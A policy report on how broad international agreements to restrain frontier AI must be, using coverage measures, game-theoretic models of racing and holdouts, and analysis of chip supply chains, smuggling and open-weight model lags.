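# How broad international agreement on advanced AI must be: every major government and company, or a smaller coalition

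## What would have to be agreed, and by whom?

In an international agreement on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments, companies or both accept common duties or limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such an agreement mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies and state projects able to train these systems. Existing international texts on AI include the OECD's principles (2019), UNESCO's recommendation on ethics (2021) and the Council of Europe's framework convention (2024), the first legally binding treaty on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that many researchers find these efforts insufficient because much of what exists rests on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

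The case for acting internationally starts from the fact that AI products and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it. They add that the geopolitical rewards of fast development may discourage states from regulating adequately.

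Some proposals go further and ask for restraint, which means deliberately not developing a technology, or developing it more slowly than one could. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down. Any of these companies could in theory slow its own work, but Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the industry's proposals depend on collaboration and, to an extent, on government regulation. Each company and each government wants to know what its rivals will do. The question of breadth is how many of them must take part before restraint is worthwhile.

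In this report, a capable actor is a state or company that could build the restricted technology if it chose to. A holdout is a capable actor that stays outside an agreement, so a country that declines to sign but has no AI developer, no chips and no prospect of either is not a holdout. A free rider benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. Holdouts are often free riders, unless they are cautious anyway, and signatories that cheat are also free riders.

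### Four things an agreement might do

The least demanding aim is to report incidents, so that parties warn each other when something goes wrong. The presidents of the United States and China took a step of this kind in September 2026 by agreeing on a line of communication about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* describes its purpose as urgent communication about AI incidents, with the details still open on 19 November. A party that reports incidents gives up some secrecy and may be embarrassed, but it can go on building as before. A developer's absence does limited damage, because a warning between two members is useful to both whether or not a third takes part.

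Sharing safety standards is more demanding, because parties would have to test their systems in comparable ways, publish results in a common format and submit to the same audits. In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, governments and companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the developers among them promised mechanisms for shutting their models down. The text sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. Testing takes money and time, which a competitor outside the agreement saves, so broad participation begins to matter. A common standard is also hard to write, even among willing parties. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science in which changing the wording of a prompt can significantly shift a model's results.

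Pacing development means that the parties advance more slowly than they could. A member that slows down gives up an advantage that a rival can take. Huamani and Chan list domestic and global competition, the profit motive and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China as obstacles. A standard can become a pacing rule if someone has the power to slow or stop development when a model fails to meet it. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, for example, public AI safety institutes would audit large models during development, and member states would have to pause any model that the institutes judged to pose an unacceptable risk.

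Halting is the most demanding aim. If one capable actor carries on, it may build the system that everyone else gave up. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, from the same review, would prohibit any model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Other proposals would forbid development past a level of "unacceptable risk" until adequate safety mechanisms exist. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

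The compute threshold in an agreement also determines who counts as a capable actor. Proposals measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and their thresholds for regulation range from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, ten thousand times higher, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Far more organisations can reach the lower threshold, so a stricter rule needs the consent of more parties. The number of capable actors is also likely to grow if current trends persist. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If it keeps falling at anything like that rate, a list of capable actors that is complete when the parties sign will later be too short.

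### Whose consent might matter

The states that host frontier developers can regulate them directly, and the most important of these are the United States and China. Neither government's consent is easy to get. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments can still agree on narrow points. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, although VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It does not restrict the development of frontier systems.

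A second kind of state controls part of the chip supply chain. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, and few countries make the chips or the machines that produce them. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have used that position to block sales of certain chips and chipmaking equipment to China. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a declaration on AI supply chains with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The group's purpose is to protect supply, and its declaration places no limits on AI. But rationing chips would require agreement from several of these governments and from Taiwan, which makes most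 of the world's most advanced chips and did not sign.

Most countries only use AI. Their consent matters less for stopping a dangerous training run, but it still matters because they are markets, they lend an agreement legitimacy, and some of them have the electricity and land for data centres. Restrictions can also be evaded through these countries, so new US rules of 16 November 2026 cover both chip sales to China and overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

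Companies can be parties to an agreement even when their government is not, as OpenAI and Anthropic were when they signed the Paris Call. A company can adopt a rule faster than a legislature can impose one, but it can also drop the rule faster. Companies that rent out computing power matter too, because they can see who is running a very large training job and can refuse the customer.

### Three measures of breadth

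A "broad" agreement may mean one with many signatories, one that binds a large share of the actors capable of building advanced AI, or one whose members can constrain those who stay out. An agreement can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. The measure that matters most for restraint is coverage, the share of capable actors that an agreement binds or effectively constrains. Signatories that could not have built the technology anyway don't count toward coverage.

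A treaty with fewer signatories can stop more developers. Suppose that ten developers in the world can train a certain kind of system: five in country A, three in B, one in C and one in D. In the first treaty, 150 states, including D, promise not to allow such training, but A, B and C do not sign. This treaty covers only one of the ten developers. In a rival treaty, only five states make the same promise: A, B and three countries that make essential parts of the chips. They also agree to sell nothing to developers outside the treaty. This treaty covers the eight developers in A and B, and the one in D also has to stop because it depends on imported chips. The developer in C has a domestic supply and continues.

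| | Treaty of 150 | Treaty of five |
|---|---|---|
| States that sign | 150 | 5 |
| Developers bound | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Outside developers effectively constrained | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 10% | 90% |

Whether 90% is enough depends on the aim. It would be excellent for incident reporting, but a halt might fail if the developer in C can do the harm alone. The percentage also counts all ten developers equally, although it would matter a great deal whether C's developer was the strongest or the weakest.

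The Paris Call is a current example, though sources differ on who signed it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six governments and ten companies. They differ on Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and the company Sakana AI. All three governments took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the count of six may rest on an earlier list. Neither source includes the United States, China, Google or Meta among the signatories. For coverage of frontier developers, the signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic matter more than those of Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and Google's absence matters more than all the smaller signatories together. The companies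 that signed are only loosely bound, since it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

A coalition's power over outsiders is harder to measure than its number of signatories, and it can weaken over time. US chip controls constrain Chinese developers without their consent. But Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence, and attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips. He thinks that effort is probably many years behind. If it succeeds, a coalition that relies on export controls will have less power over outsiders, even if no member leaves.

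### The two positions

One side holds that an agreement must cover every developer, because a single unrestrained one can cause the harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the danger of AI, makes this argument in passages that *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes and disputes. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, and that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it. On this view, a joint refusal by all the large actors only delays the harm unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide.

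The argument for including every developer is that a single holdout could cause the harm. If nine developers in ten decline to build a system that humans cannot control, the tenth can still build it, and everyone lives with the result. Economists call this kind of shared protection a weakest-link good, because whoever contributes least sets its level for all. Pollution is different, since most of it goes away if nine countries in ten cut theirs.

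The other side holds that few actors matter and that behaviour can converge without a universal treaty. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, guesses that convincing "the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs" would bring a decent slowdown, though she admits that she has little evidence for it. She also disputes that coordination has to mean a treaty that every party wants to break. Almost nobody eats sand, even without an agreement against it, because people can see that it is bad for them. If advanced AI is a bad bet for whoever builds it, then spreading good information would do much to restrain the builders. Stigma and similar local laws could restrain them further, as they seem to have done for the genetic modification of humans.

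Events since 2022 have partly tested her guess. Several of the leaders she had in mind now say publicly that development should slow and that they should slow it together, but convincing them has so far proved easier than coordinating a slowdown. Others disagree. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* names the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to press ahead at full speed.

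The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. Yudkowsky judges restraint by whether it prevents the disaster for good, so he considers a two-year delay a defeat. Grace considers it a gain, because safety research continues in the meantime and politics may shift. The sides also disagree on the factual question of whether rivals who understand the danger would still do better by racing.

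Some proposals combine both views by starting with a small group of countries and aiming for worldwide effect. Scholefield and colleagues write that an effective treaty would have to include the United States and China, and they see trade as a way to bring in the rest. They discuss a scheme by Robert Trager and others in which an international body would certify states that meet common standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the leading AI powers adopted such a rule, staying outside would become expensive. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, also starts with the United States and China and aims to cover the whole world. Such proposals depend on the members' power over outsiders. By contrast, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states on 23 November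 2026 to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by the following year.

No agreement to restrain frontier AI has yet had time to succeed or fail, so both sides argue from other technologies. Nuclear weapons are the obvious comparison because they are immensely valuable to states, yet few states have them, partly because of treaties and inspections. The comparison is imperfect, and an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating Cold War arms treaties. The favourite example of countries converging on restraint is germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that children inherit the change. Grace observes that countries barely pursue it, without any explicit coordination, and that China imprisoned a scientist who used the technique on babies. Gene drives are genetic elements that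 pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring and so can spread through a wild population. They are the closest biological parallel to the fear of a single unrestrained developer, because one release could spread a drive across borders without the neighbouring countries' consent.

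## Does one holdout undo everyone else's restraint?

The fear of a single unrestrained developer rests on an assumption about how separate efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three possibilities. Suppose three countries put 5, 4 and 1 units of effort into some common protection. If efforts add up, as economists had usually assumed, everyone gets 10 units of protection. If the protection is a weakest-link good, meaning the smallest effort sets the level for all, everyone gets only 1. If only the largest effort counts, everyone gets 5, and the other two countries' efforts add nothing.

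Problems between states differ in the same way. Scott Barrett's examples in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) include asteroids, climate change and polio. One country with a good enough rocket could deflect an asteroid for everybody. Slowing climate change depends on total emissions. Polio has to disappear everywhere, since a virus that survives in one country can spread back to the others.

AI can resemble any of these problems, depending on the aim. Finding a method that keeps AI systems under human control is a best-shot problem, because one laboratory can find it and publish it for the rest, though the rest still have to use it. Reducing ordinary accidents is closer to a sum, since each developer that tests its models properly prevents some accidents. Preventing anyone from building an uncontrollable system depends on the least careful developer, but only if one such system could do worldwide and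 irreversible harm. If AI instead does its damage gradually, through many systems in many places, restraint works more like a sum, and one holdout matters much less.

Hirshleifer's result for weakest-link goods is more hopeful than the name suggests, because he found that people undersupply them less than ordinary public goods. They undersupply best-shot goods more. A country that fails to do its part in a weakest-link good loses the protection along with everyone else, so it has little to gain from free riding. With a best-shot good, each country can wait for another to provide it. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed the prediction.

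This is reassuring only if every participant wants the protection and gives up little to provide it. A country gives up very little by vaccinating against polio, but a developer that holds back may lose a fortune or its lead over a rival, and it may not believe there is any danger. Barrett's book of the same title covers "mutual restraint" and weakest links in separate chapters.

### The odds that someone goes ahead

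Someone may break ranks even if nobody is selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) imagines twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles. Nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and releases the particles, and the average temperature drops by almost a degree. All twenty wanted what was best for the world, but one error of judgement was enough to decide the outcome. This pattern is called the unilateralist's curse. In one of the paper's real cases, a grazier named Thomas Austin started Australia's rabbit plague by importing a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, which many other people could also have done.

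If each of n capable actors goes ahead with probability p, independently of the others, then all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Capable actors (n) | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% | 99% |

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of building, the chance that at least one builds is 14% with three actors and 64% with twenty. To bring the chance down to 14% with twenty actors, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 0.8%.

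Here n is the number of capable actors, whether or not they have signed the agreement. A national law can lower n. If five companies in one country need their government's permission, one decision replaces five. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that relying on national laws can create the same problem between nations, because the most optimistic country is the most likely to allow what the others forbid.

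The formula also describes a single decision, but actors have to keep restraining themselves over time. If three actors each have an independent 5% chance of going ahead every year, the chance that at least one does so within five years is 54%.

In the paper's model, p comes from errors in estimating the venture's value. Each actor's estimate has some random error, and the actor goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single actor wrongly proceeds about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about 50%. The venture goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is positive, and that estimate tends to be further from the true value when there are more actors.

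The assumption that actors decide independently is doubtful. Developers read the same research and watch the same accidents, so they will often make the same mistakes, which makes a lone dissenter less likely. If all twenty actors always decide alike, the chance that somebody builds is 5%, the same as for one actor. In a milder case, suppose that half the time the general mood is cautious and nobody builds, and half the time it is confident and each actor builds with probability 10%. Each actor's overall probability is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the twenty builds falls from 64% to 44%, which is still far too high for an irreversible disaster. But rivalry raises p, each actor's probability of building, because an actor that expects others to build has more reason to build first.

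Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors in this position should defer to the group, for example by holding a majority vote among those able to act. This works if everyone defers. They also consider a nation that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, and suggest that the others might exclude it from the vote. Excluding it would not stop it from going ahead.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" also acknowledges that lone action has often turned out well. It gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. A developer that ignores general alarm about AI might also be right. The curse is still a reason for caution, because nobody can be sure beforehand and a mistake about superintelligence might leave no chance to correct it.

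The same arithmetic applies to treaties that take effect only when every party ratifies. If each of twenty states independently has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty fails 64% of the time. Requiring unanimity for fear of what one holdout could do allows any single state to block the agreement.

### Two players who fear the same disaster

Developers also respond to each other. Grace models this with simple games in which two players, A and B, can each build a powerful AI or hold back. Building lowers a player's payoff by 1. If only one player builds and the world survives, the builder takes the other's possessions, worth 10. If anyone builds, there is also some chance of ruin, in which case both lose 10. If that chance is 50%, the expected payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

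| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A lone builder loses 1 by building and then has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, for an average of −1. The player who held back loses 10 either way, to the builder or to the disaster. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, so each loses 1 by building and has an even chance of losing another 10, for an average of −6.

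A does better to match whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building, and if B builds, A gets −6 by building and −10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for hares if they doubt each other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once the players reach them.

The kind of game depends on the chance of ruin, r. A side that builds alone can expect −1 + 10(1 − r) − 10r, or 9 − 20r. If both build, each can expect −1 − 10r. A side that holds back while the other builds always gets −10. Building alone beats mutual restraint when 9 − 20r is above 0, that is, when r is below 45%. If the other side builds, building too beats holding back when −1 − 10r is above −10, that is, when r is below 90%.

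Below 45%, the game is an ordinary arms race (a prisoner's dilemma), in which each player builds whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Between 45% and 90%, it is a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back only if the other does. Above 90%, neither player wants to build, even if the other does.

In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to build. If A puts that probability at q, building is the better bet whenever q exceeds 2 − 0.9/r. At r = 50% the threshold is only 20%, so if A sees a one-in-four chance that B will build, A should build too, even though A would much prefer that neither did. At r = 70% the threshold rises to 71%. The more dangerous the players believe AI to be, the less they need to trust each other. Inspections that lower q matter a great deal when the players think the danger is middling.

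Grace stresses that the parameters are made up, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the research cost of building powerful AI. If the penalty for ruin is 100 instead of 10 and nothing else changes, the lower threshold drops to about 8% while the upper one stays at 90%. Two players who take extinction that seriously are in a stag hunt over most of the range, rather than the arms race people usually imagine.

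Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this in a personal capacity, finds a similar structure using different numbers. He imagines two countries that might rush to build superintelligence. From one country's point of view, the chance of extinction is 50% if it rushes alone, 60% if its rival builds superintelligence first and 10% if neither rushes. If its rival is rushing, the country has a strong case for rushing too, because it trusts its own safety work more and would rather be the one leading the world if humanity survives. But if its rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%.

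Whether rushing is worth the added risk depends on how much the country wants to lead. If extinction counts as 0 and a surviving world under its own leadership counts as 1, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither side dominates. Restraint is better if the country values that shared world at more than about 0.56, so a government would rush only if it strongly disliked sharing power with its rival.

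### The holdout who does not believe in the danger

The players in Grace's and Carlsmith's games agree that a disaster is likely if someone rushes. But a real actor may not believe in the risk at all, notes Carlsmith, who credits the point to Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk. Such an actor will rush whatever it thinks others are doing.

One sceptic is enough to spoil the outcome for the other players in Grace's game. Suppose a third player, C, puts the chance of ruin at 5%, while A and B still put it at 50%. Suppose also that surviving builders split a prize of 10 as long as someone held back, and that anyone who holds back while another builds loses 10. By C's estimate, building alone is worth 8, and building beats holding back whatever A and B do, so C builds.

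If A holds back while C builds, A loses 10. If A builds too, its expected loss is 3.5 if B holds back and 6 if B also builds. Both losses are smaller than 10, so A builds, and B does the same for the same reason, though neither has changed its mind about AI or about the other. All three end up building, at an expected loss of 6 each by A's and B's estimate. If C had shared their view of the danger, all three could have held back at no loss.

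An agreement may not solve this. Under Grace's payoffs, C would accept a pause that bound everyone, because C expects to lose 1.5 units in a three-way race. But those payoffs give AI no value beyond what the winner takes from the loser. If an AI that does not cause ruin is also worth more than about 1.6 units to each builder, for instance through cures or economic growth, C prefers the race to a universal pause. Carlsmith describes actors like this, who would not even want to join a regime in which everyone slows down.

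The decisive holdout is therefore one that doesn't believe in the risk. A developer that stays out only because it fears its rivals may join once it can verify their restraint. Inspections give a sceptic nothing it wants, so the others have to change its mind, offer it something worth more than the technology, or stop it from building. The unilateralist's curse also makes such a holdout likely. As the number of actors able to build the technology grows, the most optimistic of them tends to be further from the average view.

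A holdout may refuse to sign because it doubts the danger, or because it fears the danger but expects others to keep racing. It can be hard to tell which from outside. Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt, the belief that an opponent will defect can be self-fulfilling. A government that takes every refusal for disbelief will start racing against rivals who would have stopped.

C's power over the others also has limits. If A and B put the chance of ruin above 90%, they gain nothing by following C. If C is years behind, they have time to persuade it before they need to respond. And if they can deny C the chips it needs, C's opinion of the danger hardly matters.

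### Why fewer or slower racers may still help

In Grace's simple game, the probability of ruin is the same whether one side builds or both do, so A's restraint cannot protect anybody from C. In this respect, the claim that one holdout undoes everything is a doubtful assumption of the game. If each project carries a separate 50% risk, two projects bring ruin 75% of the time. The point above which A should hold back even against a builder then falls from 90% to about 68%. Carlsmith observes more generally that if a country's own rush adds to the danger without enough benefit in return, going slow can be the only rational outcome for both sides.

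The difference is easier to see with smaller risks. Five projects that each carry an independent 10% risk of disaster together create a 41% chance of one. If four stop and the fifth carries on, the chance is 10%. The halt has failed badly, but the risk is still much lower. The gain shrinks if all five would have made the same mistake, because the fifth project alone then carries most of the danger.

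The number of competitors also affects how careful each one is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

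If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten. A team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, so more competitors make it less likely to win and give it less reason to be careful. Less enmity also lowers the risk. With e at 0.5 and μ still at 1, the chance of disaster drops to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

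Extra teams also always increase the danger when everyone's capabilities are public. When each team knows only its own capability, Armstrong and colleagues find that the effect can reverse, because only the weaker teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e at 1 and μ at 10, their formula gives a 1.3% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. But the effect reverses only when skill matters much more than cutting corners, and the danger is small in that case anyway. To reduce the number of teams, they recommend encouraging groups to merge.

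The model gives reason to favor an agreement that removes some racers or makes them less hostile, even if others keep going. It is little help in judging a halt, because in it some team always finishes the race and none can choose to stop.

Grace objects to treating a rule as worthless because it would not obstruct every dangerous project. She also tried a more elaborate game, in which two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, an unaligned AI (one that does not share its makers' aims) has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the opponent spends nothing on safety. The first player has a 50% chance of winning if it also spends nothing on safety, and no chance if it spends everything on safety. Half of its safety work carries over to the opponent. Grace finds that the first player should still put everything into safety, because bringing the opponent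 halfway to full safety is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

She says that these models "probably aren't very good" and that the answer is sensitive to the parameters. The example also depends on the rival using other people's safety research. A rival that is merely in a hurry may use it, since it is free. One that thinks the danger is imaginary may not, and then the others' restraint achieves much less.

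A developer with a lead can also slow down without anyone else's consent, but only until its lead runs out. Carlsmith calls this burning a lead. A developer that drops out and falls behind can keep publishing safety research, but those that stay in the race still pose the danger it wanted to avoid. Even so, Carlsmith thinks limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, because the first few extra years would be the most valuable for safety research.

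## How many actors could build frontier AI, and how long would a lead over the rest last?

The time leading developers could gain by holding back, alone or together, depends on how many developers are near the frontier and what the others would need to reach it.

### Who is near the frontier

Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* lists six developers in the top tier as of March 2026. Four are American (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now called SpaceXAI) and two are Chinese (Alibaba and DeepSeek). The ranking comes from a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and its scores work like chess ratings. Anthropic had 1,503 points and DeepSeek 1,424, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 61% of the time.

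The American lead is clearer on technical tests. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In spring 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 159 on the index. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157, and models from three Chinese companies, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, scored between 150 and 152. Adding Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai to the Stanford list makes nine companies, five American and four Chinese.

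Nine companies are at or near the frontier, but only two governments, those of the United States and China, have authority over them. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's data shows that these two countries account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

The distribution of chips is a better guide to who could join them. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the total at the end of 2025. It also reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use (*AI Chip Owners*) and that a great deal of compute lies outside the top laboratories (*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). Microsoft, Amazon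 and Oracle could therefore supply a new frontier developer, or become one if they hired the right people, so a count of today's developers gives only a minimum for the number of capable actors.

### Which states could cut off the chips

The supply chain for an AI chip has four main links. A firm designs the processor, and a factory prints the design onto silicon. To do this, the factory needs lithography machines, which use light to project very fine patterns. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough so that it doesn't sit idle.

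| Link | Main firms outside China | Host states | China's substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | Huawei, whose best chip is about half as fast as an Nvidia chip from 2022 |
| Lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No advanced machines likely until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC, at about half of TSMC's transistor density |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT and XMC, about two generations behind |

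Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. MIRI says that TSMC does this in only a couple of plants, and that ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that today's best chips require.

Chip production depends on every link in the supply chain, so a state that controls one whole link can stop supply on its own. Taiwan could do so fastest, by stopping TSMC from taking orders. The United States could forbid its chip designers to sell. The Netherlands could stop the supply of new lithography machines, but factories would keep making chips with the machines they already have. South Korea could not stop supply alone, because the American firm Micron also makes the memory. The smallest group that could stop supply is therefore a single state, either Taiwan or the United States.

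But a block by one state would be easy to get around. If only the United States refused, TSMC could make chips for foreign designers, as it made the processors in Huawei's leading chip of 2025. If only Taiwan refused, chipmakers elsewhere could buy ASML's machines and expand, although this would take years. A lasting block needs the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and it would be stronger with Japan, which also supplies chipmaking equipment. These states could deny the best chips to any outsider, but they would also need China to stop all new AI chips.

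### How far China has replaced each link

Huawei's Ascend 950 delivers about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei's software is also less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Chinese developers can train on weaker domestic chips, but at a higher cost.

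SMIC has to make chips with older lithography machines and pass each layer through them several times, which costs more and slows production. Epoch does not expect SMIC to get beyond 5-nanometre-class chips this decade, while TSMC plans to introduce 1.6-nanometre-class chips by 2028.

Memory is the tightest constraint. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT is expanding its production of this memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. Until that capacity arrives, Huawei depends on a small domestic supply, smuggled memory and slower substitutes.

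Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal on paper to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. If Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, its output could be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions, Huawei's output in 2030 would reach only 12% to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

These comparisons matter in a race. If the leaders freeze, the outsider's absolute number of chips matters more, and China's is large. Epoch roughly estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An H100 running at half its peak speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 10^15 operations a second, so that training run would occupy about 58,000 H100s for 100 days. Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent on paper to fifteen times that many H100s, although half of its chips are designed for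 running models rather than training them. The optimistic figure for 2030, 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, is about as large as the world's stock, which Stanford HAI counts as 17.1 million.

Controlling the chip supply can therefore keep China behind the advancing frontier for years, but it would be much less effective at keeping China below a fixed level of capability.

### Chips that are already outside

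Cutting off the supply of new chips does not remove those already sold. If the 18% of compute outside the United States and China applies to Stanford HAI's total, that share is about 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for some fifty training runs on the scale of Grok 4 at once. The owners would have to bring the chips together, and many of these owners may be American cloud companies that an agreement could bind. MIRI points out that chips also break down with use and become obsolete, so an outsider's stock would shrink if the chips were not replaced.

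Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this gap consistent with smuggling.

Developers can also use chips abroad without importing them. When Epoch AI made its smuggling estimate in April 2026, US export controls generally let Chinese customers rent chips in data centres outside China, subject to checks on the customer and the purpose. The US rules of November 2026 now cover such rentals.

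### The lag of open-weight models

An outsider may not need to train anything if someone else publishes a capable model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and nobody can recall the copies. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or 8 points on Epoch's index, and the gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

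The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The two figures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps. The post *How far behind are open models?* also compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot practise on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

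In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025. The July results apply only to hacking, and AISI does not claim that open models will reproduce the unusually large jump that closed models made in April 2026. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a later model in the series, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months on hacking tests.

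These lags apply when the leaders keep advancing. If the American developers froze development and the Chinese publishers continued, anyone could probably download a model as capable as the best American ones within a year. If the Chinese publishers joined the freeze, the next developer would start much further behind, with far fewer chips.

### How long a frozen frontier would hold

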